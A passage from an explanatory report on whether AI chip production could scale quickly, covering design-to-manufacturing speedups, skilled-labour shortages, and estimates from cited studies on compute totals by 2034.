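New designs are another way to get more from existing fabs. Negele's *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* studies the steps from a finished chip design to mass production on an existing process, and concludes that firms could probably speed these up by spending more than makes economic sense today. A boom in AI or robots could easily make that spending worthwhile.

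### Would skilled workers run out?

Over a longer period, a shortage of skilled people could limit chipmaking more than the time it takes to build a fab. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that larger orders take longer because they involve more of the supply chain. It estimates that an order for 100,000 accelerators would take months to years, because Nvidia would have to negotiate for more of TSMC's capacity. An order for ten million would take three to five years, because TSMC would need new fabs. An order for a billion would require the world to train more engineers and technicians and expand everything from construction firms to neon extraction.

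The middle estimate was too slow, at least for computing power. By the end of 2025, less than three years after that analysis, the world had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, which are faster than the chip the analysis used as its unit. The industry did this largely by improving the chips and taking capacity from other products, neither of which would be enough for an order a hundred times larger.

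Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt (2025), in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, also identify skilled labour as the main limit. They think a large expansion of manufacturing is plausible, but that it is unlikely on its own to provide more than 10^36 operations in total by 2034. Their abstract gives no workforce figures to explain how they reached that total.

The limit of 10^36 operations is extremely high. An H100 running all year at full speed does about 6 × 10^22 operations, so reaching the limit would take 16 trillion H100s a full year. Even if accelerator sales kept growing 2.5-fold every year until 2034, all the chips sold by then could have done less than 1% of that. To reach it, sales would have to grow more than fivefold a year. If 10^36 means the total number of operations AI chips could perform by 2034, the study is an argument against the most extreme forecasts but doesn't conflict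 with a doubling every year.

AI would also ease the shortage by taking over engineers' desk work and helping to train technicians. Even a full technician's qualification takes about two years, no longer than building the fab, so a chipmaker that begins training people when construction starts can have them ready when the fab opens. Toolmakers have less time, because they need their new staff before they can build the extra tools, and those tools have to leave the factory by month 18 of the 30-month timeline.
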